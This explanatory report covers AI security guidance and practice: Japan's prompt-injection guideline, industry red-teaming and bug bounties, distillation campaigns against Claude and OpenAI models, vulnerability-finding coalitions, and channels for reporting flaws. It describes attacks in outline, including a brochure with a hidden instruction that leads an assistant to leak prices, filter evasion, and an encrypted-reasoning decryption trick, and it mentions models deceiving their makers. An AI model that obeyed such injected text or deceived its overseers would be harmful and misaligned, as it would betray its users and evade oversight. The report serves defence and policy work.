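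They are more useful when the attacker is an employee who types the malicious instruction, though even then they can fail. The company Hirota Kaihatsu gave an example in the consultation. A user asks a model about a neglected security hole and gets an answer about webcams that still have their factory passwords. The user then types "do that". A filter that checks only the last message does not flag this. The annex suggests limiting the number of exchanges in a conversation, which makes the attack harder but also inconveniences people with long, legitimate questions.

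The firm can run similar filters on the brochure before the model reads it, and this check is the most likely to catch the hidden line. A list of phrases works quickly. A second model can also recognise a reworded instruction, but it makes mistakes and slows the assistant down, so the ministry advises using both.

Filters also block legitimate material. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, reported a trial in which a harassment detector flagged every legitimate exchange about the content a company dealt in. An engineering firm might have the same problem with its manuals because they are full of instructions.

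**Checks on the answer.** Before the colleague sees the answer, another filter can check it for things that should not be there, such as passwords, personal addresses or the names of internal database tables. It could also remove addresses of unknown outside servers, which would stop this particular theft. Filtering out the prices themselves would be harder, since an answer about suppliers' terms should contain prices. The filter also cannot easily tell a dishonest recommendation from an honest one.

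**Permissions.** The firm can restrict the assistant to documents that the person asking may read. The annex describes two ways to do this: tagging each document with the departments and ranks that may see it, or keeping separate stores for separate groups. If the colleague has no access to salary files, the hidden line cannot make the assistant retrieve them when it answers the colleague's question, however the supplier words it. The firm can also give the orchestrator read-only access to databases, so an injected command cannot delete anything, and require approval before the browser contacts an outside server.

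The colleague needs the quotations, so access rules alone would not protect them. The confirmation request might protect them, if the colleague reads it. One commenter warned that people who see too many such requests stop checking them, and the ministry now advises providers to consider how much the action would affect the user. Fujitsu added that fixed tags can become outdated when a document's sensitivity changes. No permission setting prevents the assistant from recommending the wrong supplier, so the firm depends on somebody comparing the quotations before it places an order.

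### Whether the advice works

Toshiba asked the ministry to state how much each measure reduces the risk, what side effects it has and what evidence supports it. The ministry replied that it had described side effects where it could, and that the expert panel's report of December 2025 cites some of the literature. Neither the guideline nor the annex gives a success rate for any measure, so they don't help a firm that can implement only two measures decide which to choose.

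The best-known independent test gives reason for caution about filters and prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Their attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. The defences included instructions and markers in the prompt, extra training, and filters. Apart from permissions, these are also the main kinds of measure in the Japanese guideline.

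The result does not mean that 90% of real attacks succeed, because the researchers were skilled, persistent and free to adapt their attacks to each defence. The supplier in the example has one brochure and may never learn whether it worked. The measures probably stop careless attackers, who may well be the majority. But a defence that stops most of a fixed set of test attacks may still fail against somebody who studies it first.

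This matters for the tests the ministry recommends. The ministry points developers to public test tools and collections of prompts, and mentions Ailbreak, an online game in which Japan's National Institute of Informatics invited people to attack language models. The game produced about 58,000 records, including 8,911 successful attacks. A model that fails against old attacks needs work, so a collection like this is a sensible minimum test. Cisco wanted the ministry to specify what a testing tool must do instead of naming tools, and one of Cisco's criteria was that the tool keeps adding new attacks. The ministry kept its list of Japanese public tools.

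The annex also overstates how well defences against altered images work. It describes them as established to some extent, and suggests detecting altered images by reducing the number of colours and checking whether the model's answer changes. It does not mention how often researchers have defeated such detectors.

Defenders of such guidance reasonably reply that nobody should rely on one filter. The ministry itself says that its measures cannot remove the threat completely and that providers should combine several. This reply combines an argument about layers of filters with a much stronger one about permissions.

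Suppose a firm uses three filters and each misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one attack in a thousand, gets past all three. But filters built on similar language models are likely to miss similar attacks. If all three miss exactly the same ones, 10% of attacks still get through, the same as with one filter. An attacker who can practise against all three together may succeed more often than that, since the 10% figure came from attacks that were not designed to beat them.

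Permissions limit the damage from an attack whether or not the system recognises it. The expected loss from an attempt is roughly *p* × *L*, where *p* is the chance that it succeeds and *L* is the damage if it does. Filters reduce *p*, though a better attacker can raise it again, while permissions reduce *L*. If the firm has 50,000 documents and the colleague may read 500, a successful injection through the colleague's question can expose at most 1% of them, whatever *p* is.

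Permission limits work only if ordinary software enforces them. If the firm only tells the model in its prompt which documents each employee may see, an injection can override the limit. Narrow permissions also make an assistant less useful, so a firm that wants it to act across many systems will be tempted to widen them. Even so, a deployer with little money should probably start by restricting documents, actions and outside connections, and add filters afterwards. The Japanese guideline lists permissions last among the provider's specific measures, though it does not present the list as a ranking.

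### How other countries' guidance differs

The UK government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice, published in January 2025, is voluntary like the Japanese guideline but broader. Its 13 principles cover AI systems in general, from design to disposal, and the implementation guide gives examples of how to meet them. Under the code, developers and operators should also publish a policy for receiving reports of vulnerabilities. The Japanese guideline has no such step, so it gives no guidance on whom a provider should tell after discovering a new kind of injection.

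Australia's guidance on the AI supply chain covers what an organisation buys in, including data, models, software and outside services. It would usefully supplement the Japanese guideline for a provider in Japan, since that guideline has only a few lines on tampered models. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines for the whole life of an AI system in 2024, and in October 2025 it consulted on an addendum about agents. Two months later, the Japanese ministry opened a consultation on its own guideline, which did not cover agents.

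The guidance that the US agencies CISA and NSA led in October 2026 is for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. A firm with a document-search assistant benefits only if the maker of its model follows the advice.

### Whether anyone reads it

New attacks will appear after a guideline is finished, so the annex ends with a list of places to look for them, including ATLAS, OWASP, the AI Incident Database, security conferences and social media. The only Japanese portal on the list is the AI Security Portal, run by KDDI Research, part of the telecoms company KDDI. The site opened in March 2025 and uses a language model to help classify material, according to KDDI's *Launch of 'AI Security Portal' Utilizing New Classification Technology by LLM* (2025). The project receives public money through the Japan Science and Technology Agency, under a research programme on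 economic security.

According to the project's annual report for 2024, the portal mainly contains a map of AI security, a literature database, and explanatory articles. The map covers attacks, defences and the harm that abuse of AI does to people and society, so visitors have to separate attacks on AI from misuse of it. Seira Hidano, who heads the project, was also one of the ten experts on the ministry's panel.

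Besides the guideline, the portal and IPA's digest, Japanese deployers can read a guide that the Japan AI Safety Institute wrote for people without expertise in AI security. It links 11 types of attack to their effects, such as leaked information or wasted computing power. Fujitsu and PwC had asked the ministry to organise its guideline similarly, by what an attack damages, but the ministry declined to change the draft.

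The publications do not always use the same terms. Rakuten and the business federation asked why the Institute writes of "model poisoning" while the ministry writes of attacks through "the introduction of a tampered model". The ministry explained that the terms mean different things, though a busy reader could easily take them for the same attack. The Institute's term covers changes to a model's data or training program, while the ministry's covers an attacker supplying a tampered model for others to install.

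Nobody knows how many deployers follow the advice. The ministry asked its panel to consider how to publicise the measures, but the guideline sets no target for adoption and no method of counting it. One commenter wanted a public list of AI services that meet the guideline, and the ministry said it would bear the idea in mind. The consultation is only weak evidence of who is paying attention. Most of the 14 organisations that responded were technology companies, security companies or consultants, and several sell products or services for the problems the guideline covers. None was a hospital or local authority. KDDI Research plans to measure the effect of its portal while running it. Visitor numbers would be easiest to report, but they would not show whether anyone had changed a setting.

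The ministry's experience with cloud services suggests that publishing guidance is not enough on its own. In October 2022 it issued a guideline on configuring these services, after wrong settings caused a series of leaks. Nakamura reports that incidents continued, and in April 2024 the ministry published a guidebook that explained the guideline in plainer language to encourage its use. In 2025, an interim report on security policy for local authorities also referred to the guideline. Such references may increase adoption more than publicity does, because they put the advice into rules that officials already have to consult. The ministry hopes for something similar with AI, and suggests that government bodies use the new guideline alongside the Digital Agency's rules on buying generative AI. A public body could then write the measures into a contract and check whether the supplier had carried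 them out.

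## What companies' research programmes find, publish and hold back

Companies that run large AI models can see attacks that government agencies and universities cannot, because the attacks arrive through the companies' own services. They also decide how much to disclose. Most of what they publish is advice, test results and accounts of attacks they have stopped. Details that would help another company recognise the same attacker usually go to a few partners in private.

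### Testing, frameworks and bounties

Microsoft has had a team that attacks its own AI systems since 2018. In January 2025 the team published lessons from testing more than 100 generative AI products. It found that simple methods, such as hand-written jailbreaks, often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks. One case study involved a flaw that had little to do with AI. A video-processing product used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common media tool, which an attacker could exploit to reach internal systems. The team also gives away its testing software, PyRIT. Outsiders can learn how to test a system from the published lessons and software, but not how each of Microsoft's products performed.

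Google's Secure AI Framework, released in June 2023, consists of six general principles, such as extending an organisation's existing security to its AI systems. In July 2024 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and others set up the Coalition for Secure AI under the standards body OASIS to write shared guidance. Rivals can cooperate on such guidance fairly easily because general recommendations don't reveal any company's failures.

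A bug bounty pays outsiders for the flaws they report. In October 2025, Google announced that it would pay $20,000, or up to $30,000 with bonuses, for the most serious flaws in its main AI products, such as one that lets hidden text make its home assistant unlock a door. Jailbreaks don't qualify, because Google thinks a bounty is the wrong way to deal with what a model says. But in May 2025, Anthropic offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on many forbidden questions. Google said it had paid more than $430,000 for AI flaws in about two years, but such a total depends heavily on which flaws a company pays for.

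### Accounts of misuse and copying

Companies also publish threat reports, which describe how people have abused their services. Chris Meserole, who directs the industry body Frontier Model Forum, summarised several for a US congressional committee (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026). In November 2025 Google described the first known malware that calls a general-purpose AI model while it runs, to generate malicious functions on demand. In August 2025 Anthropic reported on relatively unskilled criminals who used AI to develop and sell ransomware. Both are cases of misuse. A hospital can learn from them that more people may now be able to attack it, but most of what it can do in response is ordinary security work.

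Reports of model extraction are more useful for judging what companies disclose about attacks on AI itself. The usual method is distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Distillation becomes an attack when a competitor does it without permission, usually through accounts that hide the competitor's identity.

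In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the companies used proxy services that resell it. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

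A single request in such a campaign can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of asking the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its full reasoning. The copying becomes apparent when tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability, arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

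OpenAI disclosed a different technique in September 2026. Its models keep an encrypted internal record of how they work through a task, which can reveal information that the final answer leaves out. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, explains that the campaign's operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and asked the model in another to decrypt it and write it out as plain text. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, nobody broke the encryption itself. OpenAI first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users. By 28 July, when it says it fully stopped the campaign, there were 15,000 suspicious users.

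That peak works out at four matching prompts per user, compared with an average of nearly 700 exchanges per account in the campaigns against Claude. The two figures measure different things, but four prompts would hardly stand out in any account. If a group spreads its requests over several companies' models, each company may see too little to notice a pattern, which is a good reason for companies to compare what they see.

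### What the published accounts leave out

| What another company would need | Anthropic, February 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026, as Johnson reports it |
|---|---|---|
| The method | Described, with one approximate prompt | Described in outline |
| Dates | No start or end dates for the three campaigns | First activity, peak and end |
| Scale | Exchanges for each company; accounts in total | Prompts at the peak; suspicious users |
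| Indicators, such as network addresses | Shared privately with AI companies, cloud providers and authorities | Information shared privately with groups including the Frontier Model Forum |
| Evidence of who did it | Types of evidence listed, such as matching addresses and payment methods | No technical evidence |

The published part is enough to warn a company that has never considered the problem, but searching last month's logs for the same accounts requires the private part. The private part will go out of date quickly if the attackers can replace thousands of accounts, so a description of the pattern may stay useful longer than a list of addresses.

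Readers outside the private exchange also have to take the accusations largely on trust. Anthropic writes that it is publishing to make the evidence available, but it describes the evidence rather than releasing it. It also uses its findings to argue for US controls on chip exports to China, a policy it already supported. OpenAI blamed people working on behalf of Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity it saw, and told Johnson that it would not share more "for security reasons". Both companies compete with those they accuse. The accusations may still be true, but independent evidence would help readers judge them.

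In September 2026, a joint public advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) gave some support to Anthropic's claims by naming six Chinese companies, including the three that Anthropic had accused. The advisory's details also need checking, because either its dates or its list of copied models must be wrong. It dates one set of DeepSeek's copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as copied in that period include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

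Anthropic says it has built several classifiers to detect copying, but it doesn't say how many copiers they miss or how many honest customers they flag, which are the most important figures missing from its account. Suppose a service has a million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones. A detector that catches 90% of the fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and 10,000 honest ones, so almost a third of the flagged accounts would be honest. If companies followed the agencies' advice to subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers, those honest customers would get worse answers without knowing why.

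Other companies would also learn which defences are worth copying from failure rates. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said that leading AI companies have had "mixed success" in detecting, preventing and reporting misuse, and that they have to balance prevention against easy access to their products. Without figures, a buyer cannot tell how each company has struck that balance.

### The Frontier Model Forum's private channel

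The main private channel for sharing information between AI companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the Forum reported in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* that all six members, the founders plus Amazon and Meta, had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information.

The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks, data poisoning and other ways round a model's safeguards. Threats include the people trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, the routes they use and the technical indicators they leave. Capabilities of concern are things a model can do that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human control. The first two categories deal with attacks on AI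 systems, while the third covers misuse and risks that need no attacker. Most other channels keep these matters separate.

Each member of the Frontier Model Forum decides for itself what to share. The Forum provides the legal and technical arrangements for confidential exchange, and tries to connect teams at different companies that are working on the same problem. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the Forum, lists nine permitted uses of what members receive, including improving their safeguards, testing their own models, preparing for incidents and training a model to close a known safety gap. Every use must be for safety and security. These limits matter because a detailed jailbreak can reveal how a rival's product works. The Forum also says the arrangements protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust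 law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

Little is public about what the companies have exchanged. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop datasets for testing how models respond to questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives the number of items shared, how long warnings took to arrive, or what any member changed because of one. One participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* notes that the full agreement is not public either. The participant thinks a private channel could still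 help, because a company's lawyers and press office may approve sharing with a few rivals when they would refuse to publish.

The best-documented use concerns attempts to copy models. In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the three companies were exchanging information through the Forum to detect distillation. OpenAI later confirmed that it had shared its September case with the Forum. It also said that other companies' models had the same vulnerability, which is when a private warning is most valuable. OpenAI stopped the campaign two months before telling the public, so it had time to warn other companies first, but it has not published the date on which it shared the case. Outside researchers reported a similar flaw to OpenAI in August, which suggests that others could have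 found it too.

Copying is also the threat that companies have the strongest commercial interest in stopping, because a jailbreak mostly endangers the public, while a copied model also costs its maker sales. That may be one reason this exchange is more visible than the others, though a channel that works for copying could also carry information about jailbreaks. In testimony in June 2026, Meserole asked for clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share, and added in a footnote that guidance on distillation would be "especially valuable".

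Six companies are also too few to address the problem. The US agencies list Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, but Grok's maker, xAI, was not among the members Meserole named. The agencies advise companies to compare activity across model makers, cloud platforms and the services that resell access to several models. Three of the Forum's members run large cloud platforms, but smaller resellers and almost all deployers are outside it. The Forum plans a trial with other leading AI companies and wants to set up channels to governments. For now, a hospital that uses a member's model benefits from the Forum's warnings only if that member uses them to improve its product.

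### Coalitions that mostly protect ordinary software

Since April 2026, much of the publicity about AI companies and security has been about vulnerabilities that AI has found. Several coalitions use AI to find flaws, help fix them, or both. They mostly protect ordinary software, such as browsers, operating systems and the free components that other programs depend on. A company that runs an AI assistant benefits like any other software user, but a patched browser will still show the assistant a web page that contains a prompt injection.

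Anthropic started Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It gave them early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic (2026) said the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company wanted defenders to have some time to use this ability before attackers got it. The project had about 50 partners by late May, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in June.

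OpenAI's Daybreak programme also restricts its most permissive model to defenders whose identity OpenAI has verified. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) describes a version that security companies can build into their own products, and a tool, Codex Security, that scans code and proposes patches. One part of the programme, Patch the Planet, pays security researchers to check findings before they reach the volunteers and small teams who maintain open-source software. By June, more than 30 projects, including Python, had agreed to take part.

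Two further coalitions focus on coordinating fixes. The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June with members including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and several banks and telecoms companies. It provides a shared response team and a standard procedure for coordinated disclosure, and planned to start accepting reports in September (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September*). Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, has about two dozen members. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that removes duplicate reports and passes on the rest in batches.

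The published counts are large but hard to compare.

| Programme and date | Found | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Glasswing, May and June 2026 | More than 10,000 serious flaws; 1,596 reported to maintainers | 97 of those reported |
| Glasswing, after five months | About 26,000 findings; about 2,500 reported to maintainers | 202 confirmed |
| Codex Security, March to June 2026 | No total given | More than 70,000 marked as fixed by people, and over 500,000 by software |
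| Patch the Planet, first five days | Hundreds of issues for review | Dozens of patches merged |
| Athena, June 2026 | More than 20,000 findings in 500 projects | More than 2,000 patches written |

The first row takes its total from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and its figures on maintainers from Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Of the flaws reported to maintainers, 6% had been fixed. Dividing 97 by 10,000 would not give the overall share fixed, because partners were also scanning their own code and the flaws they fixed there may not be among the 97.

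The second row comes from the security company VulnCheck, which analysed Anthropic's public ledger of findings and reported that 0.8% had been fixed. That figure is correct as a share of all findings, but most of them had not reached a maintainer, so they were unlikely to have been fixed. Among those that had, the share is about 8%, and some of the rest may have been fixed without anybody confirming it. Even 8% is a poor result for the software's users, who are no safer until somebody writes a patch and they install it.

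Codex Security's figures, which look far better, count something different. A "finding" there can be any possible problem that the tool flags in a customer's code, and in most cases software decided that the problem was gone. Athena's 2,000 patches have been written, but the projects have not necessarily accepted them. The programmes' members also overlap, so adding up their totals could count the same flaw twice.

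The bottleneck for all these programmes is now checking and patching flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI both say that finding them has become easy by comparison. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, which found that in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. A few people with other jobs cannot deal with hundreds of reports a week, particularly when many of the reports are wrong. The sorting of reports that Athena, Akrites and Patch the Planet do is therefore probably more useful to these developers than another model that finds flaws.

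There are a few signs that the fixes frustrate attackers. Two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest in which researchers win money for breaking into software, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI's model had found. Five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The timing suggests that the patch fixed the flaw they planned to use, though entrants can withdraw for other reasons. In October, OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described two critical flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. The security company Calif had found one of them using an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, had independently found both. If two teams can find the same flaw, criminals probably can too, so it was sensible to prepare protections with companies such as Cloudflare before announcing it.

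### Why companies publish, and why they don't

A company that announces thousands of discovered flaws also advertises the model that found them. OpenAI's June announcement introduced a new model, an updated product and a sales programme for security companies. The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details outsiders would need to check its claims. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also disputes that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Anthropic has since put a ledger online, which allowed VulnCheck to calculate an unflattering fix rate.

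Athena's members have a commercial interest in early information as well. The coalition builds hardened versions of affected projects before it discloses a flaw, and Chainguard sells hardened open-source software. Protecting some users early is better than protecting none, but if customers get the safe version first, everyone else depends on quick disclosure.

Companies have good reason to keep some findings secret. Publishing the details of thousands of unpatched flaws would be dangerous, as would publishing a collection of working jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum says some of its material is too sensitive to release. Detection rules are also worth protecting. MiniMax changed its targets within a day of a new model's release, so it could presumably rewrite its prompts as quickly if it knew which patterns Anthropic looks for.

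Companies also withhold information for reasons that have more to do with themselves than with attackers. The Forum writes that sharing declines when participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or the loss of a competitive advantage. It also warns that companies will share less if joining a private exchange obliges them to file official reports. These fears are reasonable from a company's point of view, and a scheme that doesn't address them will receive little information. But they don't show that publication would harm the public, and a company can say it is withholding information "for security reasons" whether it is worried about attackers or about itself.

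Publishing an overall failure rate for a past period would give attackers little help, particularly if the company left out how it detected them. A company might say that the figure would encourage attackers, but a group that runs thousands of accounts already knows how many of them get banned, while customers and other defenders don't. The Frontier Model Forum could also publish how many warnings its members exchanged in a year, how long a typical warning took to reach the other members, and how many led to a change in safeguards, without naming a company or describing an attack.

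## Reporting a flaw or an attack on an AI system

Companies that belong to a private exchange can warn one another directly, but everyone else has to get a report to someone who can act on it. The report may come from a finder, such as a researcher with a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, or from a deployer whose system is under attack, such as the engineering firm whose AI assistant read a supplier's brochure containing a hidden instruction to send out rivals' prices. Both have to preserve evidence, decide whether they are dealing with a flaw or an incident, choose a recipient, decide how widely the report may be shared, and follow it up.

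### From evidence to follow-up

A language model may answer the same prompt differently an hour later, and its developer may have changed it in between. The researcher should therefore save the whole conversation, the time, the settings and the number of attempts, including those that failed. They should also record how they accessed the model, because the same model may run on a website, through an API (a connection for other programs) and inside other companies' products. Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) for *FLARE-AI*, a survey of reporting channels, that they need the model, its version, the access route and the user's location. Of these details, most reporting forms have a field only for the model's name.

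The engineering firm should copy the brochure, the assistant's logs and the browser's record of outside addresses to a place the assistant can't reach. Then it can delete the brochure from the shared folder and block the outside connections. If data is still leaving, the firm has to stop that first.

Nobody should keep sexual images of children, whether real or AI-generated, or attach them to a report, because possessing them can be a crime even for someone who means to report them. Few reporting forms warn about this. Anyone who finds such images should ask the authorities how to report them.

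A flaw is a condition that lets somebody break a system's safety or security rules. It becomes an incident when harm occurs or the rules are broken. The researcher has found a flaw, and can give the companies time to deal with it. The engineering firm has to check its browser log to find out whether it has had an incident. If a browser requested the supplier's image address, the prices were sent outside the firm, which may have to tell the rival suppliers, its insurer and perhaps the police. If not, the attack was only attempted, but the firm still has a flaw to fix.

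The best first recipient of a report is whoever can stop the harm. For the firm, that is probably the company that sold it the assistant, since the model's maker doesn't control which outside images the assistant loads. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting channels, including these six.

| Channel | What it accepts | Required fields / all fields | Anonymous reports | Allows public disclosure |
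|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 / 9–20 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 / 7 | No | Yes |
| CERT Coordination Center | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 / 23–29 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Security incidents in any system | 18–20 / 28–45 | No | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Incidents of all kinds | 15 / 53 | No | No |
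| AI Incident Database | Hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents | 7 / 19 | Yes | Yes |

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products and found that 96 had no way to report a vulnerability. Someone who finds a flaw but can't reach the company, or can't resolve the problem with it, can contact the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University. The center helps people who find flaws work with software makers, especially when a flaw affects several makers.

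Labelling the jailbreak report amber under the Traffic Light Protocol would stop a company from passing it to a rival with the same flaw, so the researcher should say explicitly that each company may forward the report to other affected makers. The firm should remove its customers' details before sending anything, and can ask the recipient to keep the firm's name out of any wider warning.

To follow up, the reporter needs a reference number, a named contact and a date for the next reply. A claim that the flaw is fixed also needs checking, because a fix to a model may only make the attack less likely to work. If a jailbreak used to work in 10% of independent attempts, 20 failures in a row would happen 12% of the time without any fix. It takes about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 1%. Few outsiders can run that many attempts without having their accounts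 suspended, so it makes sense to ask the company for the jailbreak's success rates before and after the fix.

### CISA's checklist

In January 2025 the US agency CISA published an AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook for its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), through which it works with companies and other governments. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) includes a checklist for voluntary reports. Partners send these reports by email, and organisations outside the JCDC can use the same address. CISA welcomes incomplete reports.

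The checklist has nine headings, and the engineering firm could fill in most of them:

- **Description:** an attack that the firm observed directly, and how sure it is that the activity was malicious.
- **Detection:** the supplier's server address, and when the browser contacted it.
- **Exploited vulnerabilities:** any known flaw in the assistant's software, with its CVE number if it has one.
- **AI system:** the model's name, version and maker, and the software that connects it to documents.
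- **Victims:** the suppliers whose prices leaked, and the outside systems that the model could reach.
- **Wider effects:** whether the attacker moved further into the network, and what the theft did to the business.
- **Mitigation:** the firm removed the brochure and blocked outside images.
- **Attribution:** the supplier's name, with a level of confidence because somebody else could have altered the brochure, and the matching ATLAS technique if possible.
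- **Technical data:** the hidden line, the assistant's answer, and whether anyone has seen or publicly reported the method before.

Much of the other information CISA asks for, such as changes to file extensions or the Windows registry, is better suited to an ordinary network intrusion. CISA asks for the malicious prompt and the model's response, but not for the number of failed attempts. An engineer at another company could therefore see that an attack had worked without knowing whether it worked every time or once in a thousand tries.

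CISA checks each report, combines it with other information and removes identifying details. It may then warn other organisations, notify victims, share ways to detect the attack or help to disrupt the attacker's servers. The sender's Traffic Light label limits who else may see the information. The fact sheet doesn't give a deadline for a reply. CISA excludes AI safety, fairness and ethics from the scheme, and tells organisations to handle risks to life, health, property or the environment through their own procedures.

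It is unclear whether CISA still uses the playbook. CISA has archived its press release about the launch, under a notice that archived material may not reflect current policy. The playbook itself does not carry this notice, and as of September 2025 neither did CISA's alert about it. The checklist is still a good template for a firm's own records. But anyone who plans to rely on the JCDC address in an emergency should write to it beforehand to see whether somebody answers.

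### Where the procedure breaks down for AI

The CVE scheme assigns numbers to product weaknesses that somebody can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems. EchoLeak received a number because it could take confidential data out of a Microsoft product. A jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write an offensive joke breaks its maker's rules, but it would normally get no number because no data leaks and nothing stops working. The decision depends mostly on the possible damage, so the same injected sentence could justify a CVE entry in an assistant that can read email but not in a chatbot that has no access to other data or systems.

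Companies draw a similar line in their own policies. Only 48 of the 264 companies that Piao and colleagues studied mention AI flaws. Among policies that took a position, 90% accepted reports of model extraction and 71% accepted prompt injection, but only 27% accepted jailbreaks and 17% accepted hallucinations (facts that a model has invented). A company can reasonably refuse to pay a bounty for every factual error its chatbot makes, but a researcher who finds a jailbreak may have no number to file it under and no security team willing to take the report.

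A researcher who finds a flaw in several makers' systems has to find each maker's reporting channel, fill in its form and keep track of its reply. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share outsiders' reports with competitors, although members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange information privately. Makers that receive a report may not act on it. Piao and colleagues cite researchers who told several makers of commercial language models about an attack that used a single invisible character, and most of the makers did not implement a fix at the time.

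Testing for jailbreaks may break an AI company's terms of service, which commonly forbid users to get round safeguards. The company could then close the researcher's account or threaten legal action. Many disclosure policies include a safe harbour, a promise not to pursue people who test in good faith and follow the rules. If the promise covers only the flaws the policy accepts, it may not protect somebody who reports a jailbreak. Researchers can reduce these risks by reading the policy before testing, using their own account and data, stopping once they have shown the flaw, and getting written permission for anything in doubt.

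In March 2025, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre and many co-authors, proposed three remedies. Testers would report AI flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports of a wide range of flaws and give good-faith researchers a legal safe harbour. Shared infrastructure would deliver each report to everyone it affects. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how delivery might work. Organisations would subscribe to tags, so Meta would receive every report tagged with the name of its model Llama 3.3.

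The standard form has made the most progress. Some of the same researchers built FLARE-AI, a free reporting tool, after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, CERT and MITRE. The reporter first states whether the flaw has caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Six fields are compulsory, and the reporter can fill in up to 30. The tool then produces a file that software can read, which the reporter can keep or send to several recipients at once. By June 2026, several organisations had committed to connect their own systems to it.

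Security researchers tried early versions of FLARE-AI on flaws they had already found, and the developers fixed the parts that confused the researchers. But Longpre and colleagues leave to future research whether the tool leads to more reports or quicker responses. FLARE-AI doesn't produce official filings for regulators. By default, it doesn't store reports centrally, which is sensible because a collection of unpatched flaws would attract thieves.

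Safe harbour has made less progress. The US guidelines of July 2026 recommend it but don't require companies to offer it. Companies also decide whether to cover a wider range of flaws, and a company that considers a jailbreak out of scope can decline to act on it even if it is reported on a common form.

### What the law requires

Four laws make some reports compulsory. None of them applies to a researcher who finds a flaw. The engineering firm would probably not have to report under them either, but privacy law or its contracts might require it to.

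| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Made public | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" with a frontier model, such as a loss of control that injures someone, or deception of its maker that raises the risk of catastrophe | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an authority able to respond | Individual reports stay confidential; anonymised annual summaries start in 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
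| New York RAISE Act | A critical safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by the office | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
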